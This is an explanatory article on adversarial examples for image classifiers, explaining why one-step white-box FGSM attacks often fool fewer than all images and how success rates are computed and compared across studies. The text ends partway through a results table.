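# Should adversarial examples always fool the model they were made on? Why white-box FGSM often falls short of 100% success

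## What is a white-box attack, and what does its success rate count?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier might label an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon", even though any person would still see a panda. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated such inputs for linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to compute them for neural networks by following gradients. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes much less computation because it needs only one gradient and one step.

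FGSM often falls short of 100% success, even though it works from the model's own weights. On an ordinary network, it can leave a sizeable share of images correctly classified. Many people expect it to succeed every time, so when they first see this they tend to suspect a bug, and sometimes there is one. But whether 100% was the right number to expect depends on what the attack computes and which images the reported percentage is taken over.

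### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so every output lies between 0 and 1 and the outputs sum to 1 (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016). The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

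Suppose a three-class model gives a cat photograph the logits 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 5 − 2 = 3. The model misclassifies the image once the margin falls below zero.

Training and attacks both usually use a different quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Here it is −ln 0.94, or about 0.07. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attack then changes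 the pixels to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, computes both gradients. Inkawhich (2018) also explains FGSM as the reverse of training in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library.

Raising the loss does not necessarily change the label, though. If a perturbation raises the loss in the cat example from 0.07 to 0.5, about sevenfold, the model still gives "cat" a probability of 61% and so still predicts it.

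### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that with no limit on the changes, every attack should eventually succeed, if only by replacing the picture with one of another class. So an attack needs a limit, called a budget and written ε. Most work on FGSM measures the changes in the L∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ budget of ε allows every pixel to change at once, but none by more than ε.

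Papers write ε on two scales, so their results are easy to misread. Some treat pixel values as running from 0 to 1, others as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 on the second scale is about 0.063 on the first. Budgets also differ widely between datasets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used 0.007 for their panda, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. For MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, they used 0.25. They justified this by saying that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits afterwards.

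A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients. NIST's broader definition also includes the training data, which FGSM doesn't need. A black-box attack has no access to the weights or gradients. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker has instead: the probabilities the model returns, only the predicted class, or a substitute model. An attacker with a substitute model relies on transfer, which means making examples on the substitute and using them against the target in the hope that they also work there.

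"White-box" describes the attacker's access to the model, not how well the attacker uses it. FGSM is a white-box attack, but it uses only one gradient, computed at one point.

### One step or many

The attack fits on one line:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

x is the original image, y is its true label, and L is the loss with the model's weights held constant. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if brightening the pixel would raise the loss, −1 if darkening it would, and 0 in the rare case that the entry is zero. Multiplying by ε means that every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the maximum allowed. The clip function then sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest end of that range, and the result is x′. The 2014 formula had no clipping, but Inkawhich's code includes it because an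 image file cannot hold a pixel brighter than white.

With ε = 0.25, a pixel of value 0.60 goes to 0.85 whether its gradient entry is +2 or +0.00002. A pixel that starts at 0.90 with a positive entry would go to 1.15, but clipping limits it to 1.00, so it moves by only 0.10.

FGSM ignores the sizes of the gradient entries because the budget limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the largest possible increase would come from moving every pixel as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss, however small its gradient entry. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived FGSM this way, by replacing the loss with its linear approximation around x.

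Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops the bet on a single straight line. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a repeated step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is normally much smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and sets it back to the nearest value within that limit. Implementations also keep pixels in the valid range. The attack then computes a new gradient at the new point, so it can change direction when the slope changes. Mądry and colleagues started runs at random points within the ε limit and restarted many times to see whether different starts led to different results. FGSM is the one-step case in this framework.

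*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method a year before PGD. The method starts from the original image and changes each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale at every step. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget (ε) of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. Carlini and colleagues consider the method nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start.

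All of these formulas, as written, are untargeted: any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label t. The one-step version puts t in place of y and subtracts instead of adding, so that the loss for t goes down:

x′ = clip(x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)))

Kurakin and his co-authors aimed for whichever class the model rated least likely, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. ImageNet is a large benchmark of photographs with 1,000 classes, many of them similar. Mistaking a dog for an aeroplane is a more interesting failure, and a stricter count would record a success only if the model classifies the image as the target, "aeroplane". Most complaints about FGSM falling short concern untargeted attacks.

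### Two things under one name

Neither formula contains a test of whether the model's answer has changed. FGSM returns an image, and the attacker must then run the model on it to see whether the attack worked. In the physical-world paper, Kurakin and his co-authors said that none of their methods guaranteed a misclassification, and they called every generated image "adversarial" whether or not it fooled the model.

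In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) use "candidate adversarial image" for the output of any procedure meant to produce a near-worst-case change, whether or not the change fools the network. A "misclassified adversarial image" is a candidate that the network gets wrong. They add that such images are typically of interest only when the network classified the clean original correctly.

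Much of the literature never adopted the distinction. In their abstract, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe adversarial examples as inputs that make the model output an incorrect answer, but a few pages later they report that one network misclassifies 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Under the abstract's description, the other 10.6% would not count as adversarial examples. Nothing is wrong with the experiment, but the term has changed meaning, and a reader who keeps the first meaning will think the attack malfunctioned.

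A candidate example is any image the attack produces. It is an adversarial example if the model classified the original correctly but misclassifies the candidate. If the model classifies both correctly, the original is a surviving image.

The condition on the original affects what counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues note that papers vary on it, and that some accept any change of prediction. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three competing definitions: the prediction differs from the model's earlier prediction, or from the true label of the changed image, or from the true label of the original. The three nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the changes are small, but they can disagree when the model is less accurate. If the model mistook a cat for a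 dog and the attack changes its prediction to "cat", the result is an adversarial example under the first definition and a correct answer under the other two.

### Percent of what?

A model that classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly has a clean accuracy of 90%. If it classifies only 200 correctly after an attack, its accuracy under attack is 20% and its error rate is 80%. But the model already misclassified 100 images before the attack. If the attack corrected none of those, it turned 700 of the 900 correctly classified images into errors, so its success rate is 700/900, or about 78%.

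| Reported figure | Count in the example | Value | Success rate, given clean accuracy c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, a | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | (c − a) / c |
| Error rate, e | 800 of 1,000 | 80% | (c + e − 1) / c |
| Success rate | 700 of 900 | 78% | as reported |

The error rate overstates the success rate by the clean error multiplied by the share of originally correct images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, here 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.022. The two rates are equal only when the model makes no errors on clean images or when the attack succeeds on every image the model originally classified correctly.

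How much it flatters varies. Inkawhich's tutorial attacks a digit classifier that gets 9,873 of 10,000 test images right. The code skips images that the model already misclassifies but still divides by all 10,000. At ε = 0.25 it reports 3,254 correct, which is an error rate of 67.5% and a success rate of 67.0%, hardly worth arguing about. ImageNet is another matter. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an ordinary network with 78.4% clean accuracy fell to 29.5% under a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, with ε = 16. That is an error rate of 70.5%, but a success rate of only about 62% if any wrong label counts. (These are top-1 figures. The same table also gives top-5 accuracy, which accepts the true class anywhere among the model's five best guesses, and by that measure the network still scored 57.2%.)

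The conversion assumes that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the images the model originally got right, which makes the arithmetic exact. Otherwise, the subtraction understates success when wrong answers become right. If 20 of the 200 correct answers in the example had been wrong before the attack, only 180 of the originally correct images stayed correct, and the true rate is 720/900, or 80%. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured this bias across 36 models and 19 attacks and found the estimate too low by 3.09 percentage points on average. They used black-box attacks with no limit on size, such as geometric masks and image corruptions. FGSM pushes images away from the true label, so it should correct fewer wrong answers, but that average can't tell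 us how many.

The names of these measures don't reliably show how they were calculated either. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image recognition, treats "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and the 2014 "error rate" as one measure and divides by the originally correct images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also uses "attack success rate" but divides by all images. Dong and colleagues divide by the originally correct images for untargeted attacks and by the whole test set for targeted ones. The only safe course is to find the formula or, if the paper doesn't give one, the clean accuracy.

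For comparing models, *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the success rate over originally correct images, because accuracy under attack also depends on how accurate the model was before the attack. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 30% and another's from 75% to 30%. Both have the same accuracy under attack, but the attack succeeded on 68% of the images the first model originally classified correctly and 60% of those the second did.

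*RobustBench* (2020) defines "robust accuracy" as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Accuracy under a single attack is only an upper bound on this, so a model with 20% accuracy under FGSM has a robust accuracy of at most 20%, and possibly zero.

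## Must an adversarial example fool the model it was made on?

An adversarial example must fool the model it was made on if someone has already run that model on the image and seen it fail. But many papers use the term for any image the attack returned, and such an image may not fool the model. Much of the surprise about FGSM comes from expecting unchecked images to fool the model as reliably as checked ones. People are also surprised when they retrain a network and treat it as the model they attacked, or when they expect one perturbation computed from a whole dataset to work on every image in it.

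### Replaying an example that worked

If an attacker runs a model on an image x′ and gets a wrong answer, running the same model on x′ again will give the same wrong answer, however the attacker found x′. This is because a network with fixed weights and no randomness at prediction time always gives the same output for the same input. The pixels and the model's state must be identical both times, so rounding the pixels to save a file or leaving dropout on (a training technique that randomly switches off units) can change the answer.

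An experimenter can therefore reach 100% by keeping at each image until it works. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this in one of the first papers on the subject. For an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r that makes the model answer l. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

subject to every pixel staying between 0 and 1, and searched for a value of c at which the model really did label the result l. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any answer other than l. Misclassification is part of the stopping rule here, and there is no fixed budget to run out of. An image that needs a larger change gets one.

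They ran this search on six small MNIST classifiers until each model's accuracy on the distorted training images was 0%. The average change this took, measured as the root mean square over pixels on the 0–1 scale, ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 across the models. Then they tested each model's images on the other five. Every model misclassified 100% of its own images because the search continued until it did. The error rates on images made for other models are more informative, and they ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

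Even those figures need some care. The 87.1% comes from two linear classifiers that differ only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the opposite direction the figure is 11.7%, probably in part because those images had an average change of 0.062 instead of 0.1. Another linear classifier, with a very heavy penalty, misclassified 21.1% of the images made on a two-layer network, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the same classifier gets 21.2% of the undistorted training images wrong.

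Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether the training data mattered. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then distorted test images until each network misclassified all of its own. When each network was tested on the other's distorted images, the error rates were 5.9% in one direction and 8.2% in the other, compared with about 2% on clean test images. Enlarging the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised these rates to 43% and 27%, while random noise of that size produced error rates under 3%. The likely reason is that a minimal perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one label to another. A second network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, and a larger perturbation in the same direction often crosses both.

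### The raw output of an attack

FGSM has a fixed budget and does not continue until the model is fooled, so its success rate on the attacked model can be below 100%. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues measured this on ImageNet in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). They used the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, with ε = 16/256 and 10,000 random test images, and counted any wrong label as an error. They used five networks as both sources and targets: the standard image classifiers Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception ResNet v2, and versions of two of these adversarially trained on examples from the same one-step attack. The table gives top-1 error rates in per cent, with one row per target and white-box attacks in bold.

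| Target | Clean error | From v4 | From v3 | From v3 (adv.) | From ResNet v2 | From ResNet v2 (adv.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | not given | **60.2** | 39.2 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 30.9 |
| Inception v3 | 22.0 | 43.8 | **69.6** | 36.4 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| Inception v3 (adv.) | 22.0 | 36.3 | 35.6 | **26.6** | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 30.8 | **50.7** | 31.9 |
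| Inception ResNet v2 (adv.) | 19.8 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 30.6 | **21.4** |

All of these rates include clean errors. After subtracting them as in the previous section, the white-box attack succeeded on about 61% of the images that ordinary Inception v3 had originally classified correctly, but only about 39% for ordinary Inception ResNet v2. These figures are approximate because the clean errors come from the full test set and the attacked errors from a sample.

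For the ordinary networks, access to the weights helps a lot. Examples made on v4 fool v3 on only about 28% of the images it had classified correctly, less than half the white-box rate. For the adversarially trained v3 the order reverses, and examples made on v4 fool it more often than its own do. It errs on 26.6% of its own examples and 36.3% of those from v4, or success rates of roughly 6% and 18%. Its training left it with gradients that point a single-step attack in the wrong direction. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes such defences as leaving the decision boundaries roughly where they were while damaging the gradient information.

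Undefended models can also be fooled more often by examples made on another model than by their own FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the same design and different random starting weights. A wide network with ordinary training kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM examples made from its own gradients (ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale), but only 21.3% under examples from an independently initialised copy. For their narrower network, its own examples were more effective, as one would expect, with accuracy at 27.5% under its own and 32.9% under a copy's. On MNIST, one of the undefended networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested misclassified 85.0% of its own FGSM examples and 85.9% of those from a network with a different design. The MNIST gap is too small to mean much, and the wide network is a single pair.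 Still, white-box FGSM does not always beat a transferred attack. The narrower CIFAR-10 network gives clearer evidence, because PGD examples from its copy cut its accuracy to 6.6%, compared with 27.5% under FGSM examples made with its own weights.

An attack that can change each pixel by a large enough amount fools ordinary models almost every time. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked about 500 ImageNet images that all their classifiers had labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. For the two VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, they set ε, the most any pixel value could change, to 100 on the 0–255 scale. VGG16 got every attacked image wrong, while VGG19 still got 0.6% right, or about three images.

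### A retrained copy is a different model

If someone retrains a network with the same code and data, testing the old adversarial examples on it measures transfer, because the weights have changed. If many of the examples fail, that doesn't necessarily mean the attack was faulty. In the formal definition that Tramèr and colleagues give, a white-box attacker knows the weights and even the random numbers used in training, while a black-box attacker may know the architecture and the whole training procedure but not the weights or those random numbers.

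Adversarial examples transfer between such copies because the copies learn similar things. Mądry and colleagues compared the gradients of two MNIST networks with different starting weights and found them somewhat correlated on the same image, whereas gradients for random pairs of images were not. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) measured the angle between two networks' adversarial directions after each training step and found that the directions began to align within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy had started to improve.

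Similar gradients are far from guaranteeing that an adversarial example will transfer, though. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained one MNIST network as the source and 100 more as targets, all with the same design, data and training algorithm but different initial weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images, using an attack that moves along the source's decision boundary. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. In a repeat on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 networks and 100 source images, the average was 36%.

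Those averages are low partly because the examples sit so close to the source's boundary, as the minimal examples of 2013 did. FGSM uses the full perturbation allowed and tends to land further out, so the 8% figure doesn't predict how often its examples transfer. When Mądry's group transferred FGSM examples between the CIFAR-10 copies it had trained, accuracy fell to between 21% and 33%. The more lasting finding is that transfer varies mainly with the original image. On MNIST, the expected transfer rate had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all examples but only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. Examples from most images fooled hardly any of the targets, but those from a few images fooled most of them.

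Katzir and Elovici then replaced the source with a second network that differed only in its initial weights, and made matching examples with the same attack settings. In 80% of the matched pairs, both examples had the same result on a given target. Most of that agreement came from pairs in which neither example fooled any target. Among pairs in which at least one example fooled at least one target, agreement was only 27%.

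A new random seed may change which examples transfer without changing how many do, so this result and that of *TREND* (2020) can both be right. *TREND* trained ten ResNet-18 networks, another standard design, from different seeds and found that the number of examples that transferred barely changed. The paper concludes that initialisation plays no significant role and that the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, matters more. Someone who reruns yesterday's successful examples on today's retrained network will still notice the change in which ones transfer.

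Adversarial examples also don't reliably transfer better between more closely related models. Katzir and Elovici tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees and have little in common with a neural network. The average untargeted transfer rate seems to have been 74% on the forests and only 8% between the near-identical networks. How often an example fooled one kind of target was only weakly correlated with how often it fooled the other (a correlation of 0.24).

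Recent studies measure transfer separately for each pair of source and target models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) started from 36 architectures, each trained both ordinarily and adversarially, giving 72 models and 5,184 ordered pairs. That was too many to run, so the study used eight sources and sixteen targets and treated each direction separately. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood a strong white-box attack, then tested whether the rank predicted how well their adversarial examples fooled other models. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. The paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor, so how easily an attack fools the source is a poor guide to how well it will fool the target.

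Which attack transfers better also varies. PGD examples transferred much better than FGSM examples between the undefended CIFAR-10 copies above. But in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detectors, FGSM examples kept a larger share of their success on a different model than PGD examples did, by 19.4% on average.

The clean errors that inflate the 2017 matrix are also easier to avoid now. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) runs each test on 500 samples that every source and target handled correctly before the attack, and warns that looser rules can overstate transfer.

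### Attacking the training set

FGSM applies the same formula to training images as to any others, but it may succeed less often on them. Training could have moved the decision boundary away from those images, which would make the model's predictions on them harder to change.

For ordinary training, the evidence is mixed on whether training images lie farther from the decision boundary than unseen ones. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) estimated these distances throughout training with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards a linear approximation of the nearest boundary. It sampled 1,000 training and 1,000 test images at a time, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, and found no significant difference between the two groups. The boundary moved closer to both as training went on, even while test error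 was still falling. But *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that training images typically need larger perturbations than unseen ones to change the model's prediction, and used that difference to work out which images a model had trained on.

The models in the second study may have memorised more of their data; attacks that detect training images generally do better on overfitted models. Input gradients give another reason to expect some difference for FGSM in particular. According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), membership tests treat abnormally high confidence as a sign that an image was in the training set, and input gradients collapse in those high-confidence regions. Still, the 2013 search reached 100% on training images in one experiment and on test images in the other, so neither kind of image is immune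 to an attack without a budget.

With adversarial training the gap is large. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all of its training images correctly even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. The attacker had the same weights in both cases, but succeeded on almost half of the test images that the network classified correctly without an attack.

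*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that the gap can widen as training continues. Their CIFAR-10 network reached its lowest test error under a 10-step PGD attack, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training updates). By the end of training, that error had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. Since clean error hardly moved, the success rate of the same attack on test images rose from about 34% to 44%. The same happened on three other datasets, with the largest rise on ImageNet, where the error under attack went from 62.7% to 85.5%. Rice and colleagues note that nobody can detect this from the training set alone.

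Distance from the training data seems to affect attack success within the test set too. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) attacked only correctly classified test images and grouped them by their distance to the nearest training images, measured in a space of learned features. On adversarially trained models, the success rate rose with that distance. Testing a white-box attack on such a model's own training images is therefore likely to understate how often it would succeed on new ones.

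### One perturbation for every image

FGSM computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker adds to every image. The phrase "made on this dataset" can mislead here, because a pattern computed from 10,000 images won't necessarily fool the model on all of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, never aimed for that. They looked for a small pattern v such that

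P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over natural images and δ is the share that may survive. Their algorithm goes through the images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the model's answer on an image, it moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would push that image over the boundary, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the total back within the budget if necessary. That last step, or the extra change itself, can undo the effect on an earlier image, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops once the share of changed labels passes 1 − δ.

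With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the patterns changed the label on between 77.8% and 93.8% of the very images that produced them, depending on the network. On 50,000 new images the range was 77.8% to 93.7%. So 6% to 22% of the images survived even in the set behind the pattern, and there was hardly any penalty for being new. A pattern that works this evenly must exploit something the images share, and an image without that feature has no particular reason to give way. (These rates count any change of label.)

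Patterns lose much more of their effect when moved to another network than when moved to new images. Across the six ImageNet networks in the study, patterns from one network changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels on another. The pattern from VGG-16 did best, changing more than 55% on every other network. Each pattern is a compromise between thousands of images. FGSM computes a new perturbation for each image, so its failures on the model it was made on need another explanation.

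### Three ways for an image to survive

When a white-box attack on a model fails for an image the model originally classified correctly, there are three possible reasons. Either no image within the perturbation budget fools the model, the attack missed one that does, or the attack found one but a later change to it undid the effect.

If no adversarial example exists within the budget, a better attack can't help, and only a larger ε could change the outcome. This case is also the hardest to establish, because even ten failed attacks could all have missed an example that exists.

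A miss is easier to demonstrate, because one success by another attack within the same budget proves it. Tramèr and colleagues took a random step of half the budget before using the other half for the usual gradient step. On ordinary Inception v3, this raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, and an attack with two gradient steps reached 86.3%. So for at least one test image in six, the single step missed a misclassified version within the budget.

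An attack can find an adversarial example that stops working once the image is saved. The attack computes pixel values as decimals, but common image formats store whole numbers, so saving rounds them. Petrov and Hospedales warn that this rounding can make the attacked classifier correct again, which is why they rounded the images before measuring transfer. An experimenter who checks only the saved file would count that image as a failure of the attack, even though the unrounded version fooled the model.

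## How often does FGSM fool ordinary, undefended models?

On MNIST, with ε between 0.2 and 0.25, published FGSM success rates on undefended models range from about 4% to nearly 100%. On ImageNet classifiers the rate is usually around one half, and it has not changed much with newer networks. Multi-step attacks with the same perturbation budget usually succeed on more than 90% of images on the same networks, so most of the images on which FGSM fails do have an adversarial example within the budget.

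### Handwritten digits

The earliest reported error rates were high. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got a 99.9% error rate from a shallow softmax classifier, which is a linear model with no hidden layers. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, against 79.3% for the linear model. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of test images at ε = 0.1. That ε isn't comparable with those in other CIFAR-10 experiments, because they had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

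"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" concluded that FGSM reliably fools a wide variety of models, so someone who starts with this paper could easily expect a success rate close to 100%.

FGSM fools linear models almost every time if ε is large enough. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) tested it on a logistic regression model that classified 92.7% of the MNIST test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 85.6% at ε = 0.01, 16.6% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.1, so FGSM fooled the model on about 8%, 82% and 99.5% of the images it had classified correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that when a linear model has only two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change that ε allows. On their model that separates 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and no other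 attack with the same ε could have fooled the model on the remaining 1%.

Convolutional networks are much less predictable. Inkawhich ran the tutorial's digit classifier at six budgets:

| ε | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still correct, of 9,873 | 9,630 | 9,059 | 7,793 | 5,579 | 3,254 | 1,654 |
| Success rate | 2.5% | 8.2% | 21.1% | 43.5% | 67.0% | 83.2% |

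At ε = 0.1, FGSM fools logistic regression on almost every digit and this network on one in twelve. Other small networks fall in between. In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024), a network with one hidden layer, trained for five epochs (passes through the training data), was 10% accurate under FGSM at the same ε.

Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits*, compared five network designs at ε = 0.2. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 84 percentage points for a simple convolutional network, 68 for a fully connected one, 11 for LeNet, 8 for MobileNetV2 and 4 for VGG11. Dividing these drops by clean accuracy gives success rates from about 88% down to 4%. They attribute VGG11's resilience to its depth, but depth alone can't explain it. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format, VGG11 lost 60 points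 at the same ε, more than the 54 lost by the shallower fully connected network.

Their PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.001, so it could change each pixel by at most 0.04, a fifth of what FGSM was allowed. This helps explain why their PGD results look surprisingly weak next to FGSM.

### ImageNet in 2016

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that Inception v3's error rate under FGSM was about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Since the model gets about 22% of clean images wrong, the attack's success rate was only about 53% to 60%. They also tested several attacks on ordinary Inception v3 networks at four budgets, and the table gives the remaining top-1 accuracy in per cent. Clean accuracy varies a little because the networks had trained for different numbers of steps.

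| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

An eightfold larger budget barely helped FGSM here, raising its success rate from 47% at ε = 2 to 52% at ε = 16. The one-step attack towards the least likely class even got worse between ε = 8 and ε = 16, with the model's accuracy rising from 27.2% to 29.5%. With 50,000 test images, that rise is too large to be chance, and a deeper version of the network showed the same dip and recovery as ε increased (33.5%, 30.0%, 30.0% and 31.6%). A larger budget can't make an ideal attack less successful, because it still allows every smaller change, but a one-step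 attack always uses the full budget.

Taking more steps didn't guarantee success either. At ε = 16, the two iterative attacks took the same number of steps of the same size, and differed only in whether they moved away from the true class or towards the least likely one. Moving away from the true class succeeded on about 67% of the originally correct images, compared with 99% for moving towards the least likely class. After the less successful attack, the network ranked the true class first for 25.9% of images and in its top five for 28.8%, so the attack nearly always either pushed the true class out of the top five or left it in first place. The one-step attack towards the least likely class left the true class in second to fifth place much more often, for about 28% of images.

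Results were similar across several networks. Kurakin and colleagues used 1,000 images at ε = 16 to test two Inception v3 networks with different starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and an Inception v4. FGSM produced error rates of 62% to 70%, compared with 73% to 79% for the basic iterative method and 99% to 100% for the iterative least-likely-class attack.

The basic iterative method can fool the same architecture far more often. In *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (2026), FGSM left Inception v3 with 35.6% accuracy on a sample of ImageNet images, close to the 2016 figures, while the basic iterative method left it with 2.5%.

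### One design, two very different results

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested FGSM at ε = 8/255 on three undefended CIFAR-10 networks. A ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs kept 3.0% accuracy, for an attack success rate of 96%. Another ResNet-18, trained for 100 epochs, kept 43.0%, for a success rate of 56%. A larger network, WideResNet-28, kept 28.0%, for a success rate of 70%. PGD with 25 steps reduced the accuracy of all three to 0.0%.

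The two ResNets probably differed in more than training time, so comparing them is weak evidence that longer training protects a network against FGSM. The 20-epoch network classified all the sampled training images correctly but only 81.5% of the test images, whereas the 100-epoch network reached 97.5% on test images. Eighty more epochs alone rarely close such a gap between training and test accuracy. A change such as random shifts and flips of the training images is a more likely explanation, although Gomes describes the training of both networks simply as regular.

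The samples also seem to have been small. Gomes doesn't give their size for these results, but nearly all the figures are multiples of 0.5%, which fits 200 images. At that size, the 43.0% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, so it is still far from 3.0%. On training images, the three networks' accuracy under FGSM was 6.5%, 44.5% and 31.0%, so attacking images they had already seen made no clear difference.

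Gomes ran the same attacks on 22 defended networks, and the table below shows their percentage accuracy on test images. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, apparently run here on 100 images. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks. "Least-likely" is the one-step attack towards the least likely class. Jacobian regularisation penalises a network when small changes in the pixels cause large changes in its output.

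| Network | Clean | FGSM 8/255 | FGSM 16/255 | PGD 8/255 | PGD 16/255 | SPSA 8/255 | AutoAttack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 81.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 | 0.0 |
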